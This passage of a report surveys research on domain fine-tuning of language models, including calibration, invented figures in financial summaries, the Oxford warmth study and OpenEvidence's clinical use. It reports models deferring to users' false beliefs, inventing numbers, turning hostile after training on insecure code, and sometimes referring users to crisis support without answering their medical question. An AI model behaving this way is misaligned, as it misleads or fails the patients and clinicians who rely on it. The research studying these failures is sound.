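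UltraMedical was also more confident in its errors. A model gives each option a score, and on these questions the gap between the two scores averaged 3.04 when UltraMedical was wrong and 1.64 when the general model was wrong. In a choice between two options, gaps of those sizes correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 84% for the chosen answer.

The result is less damning than it looks because of how Keng and Sun labelled the terms. All the terms, including those labelled ordinary, came from a collection in which medical experts had marked words that readers with at most a seventh-grade education would find difficult. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as ordinary if software rated its medical definition as similar to an everyday definition in Wiktionary. When UltraMedical labelled "vaccination" as jargon, its answer therefore matched the experts' original marking. The change in behaviour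 is real, but it's doubtful that all 367 answers were mistakes. An assistant that explains hospital records to patients might also do less harm by explaining a familiar word than by skipping an unfamiliar one.

### Expected calibration error

Keng and Sun measured calibration with *expected calibration error* (ECE), the standard measure. It groups a model's answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

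$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. The terms $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ are the share of those answers that are right and their average confidence. Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three bins:

| Bin (invented figures) | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
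|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 20 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Medium confidence | 30 | 70% | 60% | 0.10 |
| High confidence | 50 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |

$$\text{ECE} = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.105$$

This model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on average, and the gap is widest in its high-confidence answers, which a busy reader is least likely to check. UltraMedical showed the same pattern on both tasks, with accuracy below confidence in the high-confidence bins, while the general model's confidence stayed closer to its accuracy.

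A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its user can't tell which answers to check. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore added a second measure, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% for random confidence scores.

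Du and colleagues gave four models 1,179 questions about medical images and asked for a confidence score with each answer. LLaVA-Med, a biomedical model, had an average expected calibration error (ECE, the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 44.3 points, compared with 27.7 for Molmo, a general model. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning on domain data may damage calibration. MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 25.6. These models have different origins, so the comparison is weak evidence about tuning. All four models' confidence scores were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring between 49% and 57%, so even the better-calibrated models gave users almost no help in finding errors.

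### What changed inside UltraMedical

Fine-tuning could have changed UltraMedical's behaviour by storing new knowledge or by altering how the model used what it already had. To find out which, Keng and Sun examined the model's internal parts. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,056 of these, made up of attention heads, which carry information between words, and larger blocks, which process each word separately. Each part contributes to the score of each possible answer, so researchers can calculate how accurate the model would be if its answers depended on that part alone.

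Keng and Sun ranked the parts by this accuracy in both models. The rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for jargon, where 1 would mean the same order. The same four parts ranked highest for definitions in both models, and removing the top 20 parts lowered both models' accuracy to chance.

Keng and Sun then froze both models and trained only a multiplier for each part. This raised UltraMedical's accuracy on jargon from 53.1% to 56.1%, largely by switching off two parts that pushed its answers towards "jargon". One of them had led the model to label "tablet" and "addiction" as technical terms. The same procedure lowered the general model's accuracy by a point. Keng and Sun conclude that medical tuning amplified existing parts and did not move the knowledge elsewhere.

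That fits their measurements, but the method captures only what each part adds directly to the answer. It misses how a part changes what later parts do, and fine-tuning may have reorganised the model in that way. The multipliers recovered only about half of the gap with the general model. The comparison also can't show that medical text caused the change, because UltraMedical's training procedure may have mattered as much as the subject matter. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version but couldn't get one reliable enough to use.

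### Truthfulness after LoRA

The effect of tuning also depends on the base model and the field. Paramkusham carried out 216 training runs on three small models, combining three domains, clean and deliberately disturbed data, four training methods and three random starting points. Fifty-four of the runs used ordinary LoRA with no added safety training. The table gives scores after LoRA training on clean data for TruthfulQA, the test built around common false beliefs. The score is the share of probability the model assigns to true answers.

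| Model | Before tuning | Healthcare | Legal | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.355 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.456 |

Google's Gemma-2 2B lost 13% of its original truthfulness score after healthcare training and 11% after finance training. Llama 3.2 1B became slightly more truthful after legal and finance training. Paramkusham ran no significance tests, but scores varied little between starting points (standard deviation at most 0.013). Gemma's losses are several times that size, so they are probably real, but Llama's gains of about 0.02 are less certain. The questions cover general misconceptions, so a lower score doesn't show that the healthcare version gives worse answers about healthcare.

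Paramkusham also gave the models 200 harmful requests. After tuning, the two models with safety training complied more often, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper had reported that Llama's compliance rose from 13% to 70% after legal training. The scoring software detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", and it missed those written with a curly apostrophe. After Paramkusham corrected this, the rise was from 8.5% to 10.2%. Tuning often changes a model's style, so a scorer that depends on style can wrongly record a change in behaviour.

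### Invented figures in financial summaries

An analyst needs a summary that sticks to the source document, which TruthfulQA doesn't test. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested this with Mistral-7B, a general model. They fine-tuned one version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, and another on those examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises. Each model then summarised 240 passages, 80 of them from US companies' annual reports, and software flagged any sum of money that wasn't in the source.

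It flagged 5.4% of the base model's summaries, 82.5% of the fine-tuned model's, and 90.8% of those from the version with calculation exercises. One passage stated that data-centre revenue had grown by 142% but gave no amounts. The base model repeated the 142%. The fine-tuned model invented revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million.

The specialised model had apparently memorised what a financial summary looks like. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of its summaries and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%, whatever the passage was about, while the base model used neither phrase.

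Li and Liu's software wrongly flagged some amounts that the base model had copied correctly from annual reports, and it may have made the same mistake with the other models' output. The clearest evidence comes from 80 synthetic passages that contained no amounts, so any sum of money in a model's output had to be invented. Both fine-tuned versions invented amounts every time, and the base model never did.

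The calculation exercises taught the model arithmetic, but not when to leave a number out. A version trained only on them got 32% of 50 financial calculations right to within 1%, compared with none for the base model. Li and Liu also argue that the exercises made the model invent figures more often. They compare the mixed version with a control model trained on the same amount of data, 3,500 writing examples, which invented figures in only 64.6% of its summaries. But the control model often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left less room for invented figures, so the comparison exaggerates the harm from the exercises.

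In a small test of 10 samples per task, fine-tuning raised a model's quality score for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5 but cut its score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6. The developer of such a model could easily miss the drop in summary quality. The model was trained on a narrow set of a thousand similar synthetic examples, and a broader set might do less damage.

### How much a model learns from new facts

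Many organisations fine-tune a model to teach it facts about their own products. Porwal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B and 1,260 question-answer pairs about Lamini, a software library. On test questions that closely resembled the training questions, about 80% of the answers were correct, though on average they were nearly twice as long as necessary.

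The researchers then picked 39 function names that the base model had probably never seen and used them in a test with four increasingly difficult stages. The model correctly described 23 of the functions. In 9 of those cases it could name the right function for a task, and in one it chose the function from a list of similar names. It failed the last stage, which required explaining how that function resembled one from another company's software.

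The fine-tuned model's early success came mostly from guessing what functions did from their names. It correctly described 20 of the 23 functions with self-explanatory names, such as "add_data", but only 3 of the 16 with less informative names. The model is old and the training set small, and Porwal and colleagues didn't test the original Llama-2, which might have guessed the easy names just as well. Still, the fine-tuned model wrote fluently about Lamini despite having learned little about it. When asked whether the library could handle audio and video, it answered yes, although the expected answer was that the library isn't designed to process video.

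Training on unfamiliar facts may also damage what a model already knows. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, models learned new facts more slowly than facts that fitted their existing knowledge, and after learning the new facts, they could hallucinate more about facts they had known before.

One explanation is that the model learns from its training examples to give a specific answer whether or not it has any knowledge to draw on. This could happen when many of the examples contain facts it has never encountered, such as the dose of a drug, which it can only memorise. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews findings that support this explanation. Hallucinations increase with the share of new facts in the training data, and a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions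 resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar facts in training. Newly learned names also become more likely in unrelated contexts, much like the "USD 3.3 billion" in Li and Liu's summaries.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares three possible causes: a lack of capacity, imitation of the training answers, and interference between new facts and old ones that the model represents in similar ways. Interference was a main cause, and models forgot more when new facts overlapped more with stored ones. This explains more directly why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage to facts the models had already learned. This is also a problem for specialised models, since a new fact about one heart drug presumably overlaps most with what the model has stored about other heart drugs.

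The same paper tests two remedies. If the assistant needs only a new skill or style, the developer can freeze some of the weights, which protects old facts but prevents the model from learning new ones. If it needs new facts, the developer can use *self-distillation*, which adds a penalty when the model's answers drift from those it gave before training.

### FINCH: smaller steps when the loss is high

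Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, limit the damage by changing only the size of the training steps. The *learning rate*, $\eta$, sets how far the weights move at each step. The researchers define forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on its old tasks and prove, for a simplified form of training, that one step can cause at most

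$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the current batch of training examples, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. A batch full of unfamiliar facts has a high loss, so an ordinary step on it risks more forgetting. Their method, FINCH, keeps the first term roughly constant by setting

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L} + \varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\text{max}}\right)$$

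where $\bar{L}$ is a running average of recent losses, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\text{max}}$ is an upper limit. When the average loss is 4, the learning rate is half of $\eta_{\text{base}}$. When it has fallen to 0.25, the rate is twice $\eta_{\text{base}}$, unless it hits the limit. The model still trains on every difficult word, unlike in earlier methods that gave such words less weight.

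Prashant and colleagues tested this on facts no model could already know by training Qwen3-4B on biographical questions about 200 fictitious authors. The table shows its accuracy on those questions and the changes in two measures of reliability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so an increase means worse confidence estimates.

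| Training | Accuracy on new facts | Change in TruthfulQA | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +9.1 |

With FINCH, the model learned about as many new facts as with standard fine-tuning, and four-fifths of the loss in truthfulness was prevented. LoRA did not reduce this loss, even though it trains few parameters. Using a low learning rate throughout reduced forgetting on general tests, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. FINCH protected confidence less well, leaving more than 60% of the damage. An assistant trained this way could keep most of its old knowledge and still sound too sure of its answers.

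Apart from the work by Jeong and colleagues, all these text experiments used models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, which a university group can afford to train repeatedly. Commercial assistants often run on much larger models. A larger model has probably already learned more about a field, so fewer of the training facts would be new to it and the damage might be smaller, but these experiments are not enough to confirm that.

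### Training on bad advice

Flawed domain data can also affect a model's behaviour well outside that domain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming. Turner and colleagues (2025) found that models tuned on bad medical advice also misbehaved on subjects far from medicine. A developer who tested such a model only on medical questions could miss most of the problem.

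Flawed training data doesn't always have this effect. In half of Paramkusham's runs, the training data contained deliberate disturbances, such as misleading statements before a question or a sentence contradicting the right conclusion. TruthfulQA scores stayed within about 0.01 of those from clean data, and compliance with harmful requests showed no consistent change. The results probably differ because most of these disturbances affected the question and left a correct answer for the model to imitate, whereas the bad medical advice was itself the answer the model learned to give.

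## The Oxford experiment: training five models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) describe an experiment at the Oxford Internet Institute in which they fine-tuned five general models to write more warmly. The warm versions made about seven more errors per hundred questions than the originals. Developers who want an assistant for patients or counselling clients to sound kinder may therefore also make it less accurate, although changing how a model talks looks safer than teaching it new facts. No users took part in the study, and templates supplied every statement about a user's feelings or beliefs.

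### Making the models warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted these by type, such as factual questions, programming, advice and refusals, and sampled equally from each so that the models wouldn't specialize in one kind of task. The final set had 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 model replies.

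GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrote every reply. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), includes the instructions it was given. It was to write like the user's closest friend, validate the user's feelings and use "we", but keep every fact and add little length. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that it had done so. If the rewriting worked as intended, it added no errors to those already in ShareGPT, so if a model became less accurate, training on the new tone must have changed more than how the model sounded.

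Four of the five models were open ones, which the researchers trained with LoRA at rank 8: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. The fifth was GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's own service. To measure warmth they used an existing score, SocioT Warmth, which relies on GPT-2, a small and old language model. The score compares how probable a text $x$ is after a phrase like "My friend said" with how probable it is after one like "The stranger said":

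$$\text{warmth}(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{close relationship}) - \log P(x \mid \text{distant relationship})$$

The models trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The warmth of their replies to 1,500 other prompts rose sharply during the first two epochs and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with the version saved after epoch 2. Overtraining might have damaged later versions in ways unrelated to warmth. Human raters also judged the fine-tuned models' replies to be warmer than the originals'.

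### How many more errors the warm models made

Ibrahim and colleagues used four sets of questions with known answers. They rephrased the medical exam questions to sound like a conversation, so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

| Questions | Subject | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
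| MedQA | medical exams | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | common false beliefs | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 4.9 |

After adjustment for differences between tasks and models, the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. This was a large increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example from Disinfo. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, the original model answered that he killed himself in Berlin in 1945. The warm model began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and claimed that declassified US documents supported the escape.

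The researchers then added a statement about the user to each question. When the statement expressed sadness, such as feeling discouraged, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.24 points.

In another version, the user stated a false belief about the answer. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', but only part of that gap is sycophancy. In the preprint's version of this analysis, the gap was already 7.6 points when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added about 3.4 points. The warm models would probably have made the other extra errors anyway.

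These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's headline finding that warm models made 10 to 30 points more errors. The preprint's results for individual models explain most of the difference. The table shows each model's increase in errors, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
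| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The preprint covers 90 such combinations of model, context and belief. The gap exceeds 10 points in about a third of them, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The few gaps above 20 all come from Qwen-32B. "10 to 30 points" therefore fairly describes the worse cases, but a typical gap is between 7 and 12. The average effect of sadness also does not hold for every model, since sadness widened the gap in three models and narrowed it in the other two, including GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five.

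### Four checks on the cause

The experiments on medical and financial models showed that fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out causes other than warmth.

Four of the five warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while the fifth, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points. All five scored about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A general loss of knowledge or safeguards is therefore unlikely to explain the damage in the main tests for most of the models. These results don't show why the damage appeared in some tests and not others. MMLU and GSM8K cover different subjects from the main tests, but they also require answers in a fixed format, such as a single letter, which may give a warm model less room to go wrong.

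Length was another possible cause, because the warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877. Longer answers were slightly more accurate, by 0.32 points per 100 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points, so shorter answers explain very little of it. But a warm reply presumably contains fewer facts than a plain one of the same length, because some of it is reassurance, and adjusting for the number of characters can't correct for that.

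The most important check was a "cold" control, in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. This is good evidence that neither fine-tuning these three models on ShareGPT conversations nor changing their style has to make them less accurate.

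The comparison with cold training is weaker evidence that warmth caused the harm, because the two sets of rewrites differ in other ways, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. The instructions for the cold set asked for clear, efficient delivery of information, which may itself improve accuracy, and Llama-70B did get better after cold training. For GPT-4o, the researchers also used a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm training, because cold training was prone to sudden drops and instability. This gentler training may explain some of the cold version's stability.

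Finally, the researchers left the weights of the same three models unchanged and asked for warmth in the system prompt. Accuracy often fell, though less than after fine-tuning and less consistently. This shows that warmth can reduce accuracy without retraining in at least some models. In the preprint's figures, Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and up to 11.8 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B, however, gained 4.4 points on plain questions, and its largest average loss was 3.7.

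### Was it the warmth or the conversations?

The cold control leaves out the simplest comparison, which is to fine-tune on the ShareGPT replies as they were. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran it on three models with about 8 billion weights each: Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. One version of each trained on 15,870 original conversations and another on the same conversations with warm rewrites. Averaging their results over the three models gives these changes in score, in percentage points:

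| Test | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

The losses are about as large as those in the Oxford experiment, but the warm rewriting added almost nothing to them. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between long, rambling chats and short test questions. One of the Oxford examples fits this explanation. When a test question asked who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up and then named the wrong man. Each test was a single message, yet the reply reads like the continuation of a long chat.

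But the new experiment doesn't overturn Oxford's. It used ten times as many conversations, and the tests in the table required a chosen option or an exact match. Most of Oxford's warm models also did well on fixed answers like these. The new experiment also covered only small models, while Oxford's cold control covered only larger ones. Oxford's one 8-billion-weight model was the one that lost general knowledge. So fine-tuning on old chat logs may damage small models whatever the tone, while tone may matter more in larger models. Neither team trained Llama-70B or GPT-4o on unaltered replies, which would test this directly.

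Shi and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about whether warmth makes a model agree with false beliefs. Their sycophancy test used questions of opinion on philosophy, politics and language research. The original Llama already sided with the user 96.3% of the time, so warm training had little room to increase that rate.

### Graders, old models and crude data

Using GPT-4o to mark the answers is a less serious weakness than it may seem. On a sample of 235 answers, GPT-4o agreed with one human marker 90% of the time and with the other 86%, while the two humans agreed 96% of the time. Random marking errors would tend to shrink the gap between warm and original models. Marking errors could create a gap only if GPT-4o were biased against warm answers, and it had lenient instructions to accept an answer if any part of it was correct.

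The treatment of refusals is more of a concern. The researchers left refusals out of the scores, except on Disinfo, but the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that warm training changed how often the models refused. The original Llama-70B declined 633 of about 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm version declined only 50. If the original tended to decline the hardest questions, leaving them out made it look more accurate than it was. However, the software found refusals by searching for set phrases, so it may have missed some that the warm model worded differently.

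All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle emotion better. The best evidence on this is *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested six more recent commercial models without any warmth training. Simulated users described a rash plan, such as quitting a job to write full-time with about $75 a month in writing income. The facts and the number of messages stayed the same, but in one condition the user also expressed distress. With distress, average endorsement of the plan rose from 18.6 to 31.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. It rose significantly in five models, including GPT-5.5 (8.0 to 21.2) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (25.0 to 47.6), but not in Claude Opus 4.8 (10.1 to 6.9).

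Sensitivity to a user's distress therefore didn't disappear with the 2024 models, but the result for Claude Opus 4.8 suggests developers can avoid it. The scale probably overstates the change in advice because it also gives points for a supportive tone. A model that comforted the user and still advised against the plan would have scored higher than one that only advised against it.

Another objection is that the Oxford models learned to offer reassurance whether or not anyone needed it, because every reply in their training set was warm, including those about computer code. A good nurse comforts a frightened patient but reads out a dose plainly. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that other ways of producing warmth might have different effects, but they expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to use similarly simple methods.

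The warmth score, SocioT Warmth, is also crude. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of single replies from 1 to 5, then used the median ratings to rank pairs of replies to the same question. SocioT Warmth agreed with that ranking on only 31% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. But empathy isn't quite the same as warmth, and the Oxford team didn't rely on the score alone. Human raters had also found the models warmer.

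### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

The easiest remedy is to tell the model when to be warm. Shi and colleagues compared several system prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, including Oxford's and one with instructions to answer factual questions directly and offer a sentence or two of sympathy on emotional topics. GPT-4o rated replies to mental-health questions for empathy on a scale of 1 to 5.

| System prompt | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Empathy |
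|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and concise | 74.3% | 55.0% | 3.47 |
| Warm throughout (Oxford's) | 57.9% | 42.6% | 4.67 |
| Warm only on emotional topics | 79.5% | 61.8% | 3.64 |

The selective prompt more than recovered the lost accuracy but removed most of the extra empathy, even on questions that called for it. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same prompt produced less empathy than the plain one. Given these instructions, neither model reliably distinguished when warmth was appropriate.

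Better training data may be more effective. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned their three models on 4,803 examples of tasks like those in the tests, all with warm answers. Scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA then changed by no more than 3 points. Training on similar questions presumably helped keep those scores stable, so a developer shouldn't expect the same result on unfamiliar questions.

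Honesty was harder to preserve. On the MASK honesty test, the warm versions of three base models scored 23, 9 and 13 points lower. Versions trained to match their tone to the task did better in each case, with changes of −8, +20 and −6 points. So a warm model may still have the right answer and pass an exam, yet give a different answer when a user pressures it to.

Warmth and sycophancy also seem to be partly linked inside models. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Llama 2 7B, an old model. The researchers used *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal signals while it runs. Steering the model away from sycophancy reduced its sycophantic choices on a multiple-choice test from 85% to 46%, but also reduced its warm choices from 61.5% to 26.5%. When the researchers separated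 the two patterns mathematically and steered towards warmth at the same time, warm choices recovered to 43%, with sycophantic choices at 51.5%. In this model, at least, the method removed much of the link but not all of it.

### What to test before release

Qwen-32B's MMLU score rose slightly after warmth training, from 81.7% to 82.9%, but its error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher when a sad user stated a false belief. MMLU couldn't reveal this because its questions don't express feelings or suggest an answer that the model could endorse to please a user.

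The developer of a bedside assistant could instead write each test question in four versions: alone, with a statement of distress, with a mistaken belief, and with both. One question might ask whether a patient whose infection seems better can stop taking antibiotics early. In the hardest version, the patient is miserable from the side effects and already believes that stopping is fine. The assistant and its base model should both answer in free text, and a clinician should check a sample of the marking. The developer could then count the questions that the assistant gets right in the plain version but wrong in another. Comparing the assistant with a version trained on the same material in the material's original tone would show how much of any loss of accuracy comes from the warmth.

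The developer's test should include some users whose stated beliefs are correct. The Oxford test included only mistaken beliefs, so a model that contradicted every user would have done well on it. The developer should also count how often the model avoids the question. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical reasoning problems, the original Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question. Developers also need to test counselling assistants in longer conversations, like those of Shin and colleagues, in which the user rejects the first reply and asks only to hear that everything will be fine.

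Even a thorough test of this kind measures only the assistant. The Oxford experiment can't show how many patients would believe a warm wrong answer, and its data can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR. In a separate study of people searching for information, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed with a wrong chatbot more often when it was warm. To measure reliance, a developer would need to show patients or nurses the assistant's actual errors, in both warm and plain wording, and record which ones they accept.

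## OpenEvidence: an assistant for clinicians, its use and its accuracy

OpenEvidence is an online service that answers clinicians' medical questions from published research. A doctor might ask whether oral fluconazole, an antifungal drug, is safe in pregnancy and get several paragraphs with references. About 700,000 American clinicians used it in June 2026, whereas most of the models in the earlier sections were used only in research. The extent of its use is well documented, but the evidence on the quality of its answers is conflicting.

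### What the company sells and what it has disclosed

OpenEvidence launched in 2022, and its founder and chief executive is Daniel Nadler, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, by Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, lists the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews among the company's partners. These partnerships may give the service access to full articles that a general model's web search can't open.

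Commentators usually describe OpenEvidence as a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, so its answers depend on the passages it retrieves. For example, the risk of fluconazole in pregnancy varies with the dose, so a passage about a single low dose would be a poor basis for advice about weeks of high-dose treatment, even though the cited reference would be genuine. Eric Oermann, who directs a health AI laboratory at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, warns in a story reposted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) that retrieval can bring back the wrong references.

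TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that OpenEvidence has not disclosed its model's architecture, base model or training procedure. Accounts differ on whether the company trained a model on medical literature or has a model search it, and it may do both. Outsiders therefore can't compare OpenEvidence with its base model, which is the test that many medical models failed.

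OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians and carries advertising. This gives the company a reason to want frequent use, but it is not evidence that advertisers influence the answers. In early 2026, the company raised $250 million at a $12 billion valuation. Its main rival, UpToDate Expert AI, bases its answers on UpToDate, a long-established reference written by physicians, and is included in a subscription that costs individuals about $699 a year.

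### Who uses it, and for what

The first large study of OpenEvidence's use, *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, appeared in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. Patel, Finlayson and colleagues examined about 271 million questions that US clinicians asked from January 2024 to June 2026. The questions came from 952,008 people, including 556,200 physicians. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and 90% of users returned from one month to the next. In Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the corresponding author, Anupam Jena, contrasts this growth with that of electronic health records, which spread slowly until the government regulated them.

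Physicians within ten years of graduation used the service 2.54 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked the most questions per month. Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions, and diagnosis for only 13.9%. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the study, notes that most published tests of such tools cover diagnosis or exam questions. Less is known about how reliable the tools are for choosing a treatment or dose.

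Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, with the share of such questions ranging from 35% to 88% across specialties. This matters because the clinician is the last check on the answer. A cardiologist may notice a wrong dose of a common heart drug because she has prescribed the right one hundreds of times, but she has much less experience to draw on when she asks about an epilepsy drug. She can open the cited article, but she may not know whether specialists still follow it or what it leaves out. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) observes that these are the questions on which a consultation helps most and a wrong answer is hardest to recognise.

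Relative self-reliance (RSR) also works worst on these questions, because it leaves out users who didn't already have the right answer. For example, it would not count a cardiologist who didn't know the epilepsy dose and accepted a wrong one.

The highest share, among emergency physicians, probably overstates the problem. They treat heart attacks, fractures and overdoses every day, so much of their routine work is classed under other specialties. A language model also sorted the questions by topic, and some will have been near the border between two fields. But even the lowest figure means that about a third of the questions from specialists in that field were on subjects outside their main expertise.

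Patel and colleagues measured only use, so their data can't show whether the answers were right, whether clinicians followed them or whether patients did better. Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its articles to the company. These ties are less of a concern for a count of questions than they would be for an assessment of the answers.

### The *Nature Medicine* comparison

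In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published an independent test of OpenEvidence's answers by a team from NYU Langone and the University of Texas at Austin. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models. The general models had search tools switched on, so they could look things up as the clinical tools do.

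The first test was 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second was 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based test. The same three general models decided by majority vote whether an answer met each criterion.

For the third test, the researchers took 100 questions that NYU Langone clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, for comparison.

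| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real clinical queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models scored higher on all three tests, but by very different margins. On MedQA, OpenEvidence got only three fewer questions right than Claude. The general models also had the advantage of being more recent on the two public tests. The researchers ran those tests on the clinical tools between September and November 2025, but used general models from February 2026. All the systems answered the real clinical queries in February 2026.

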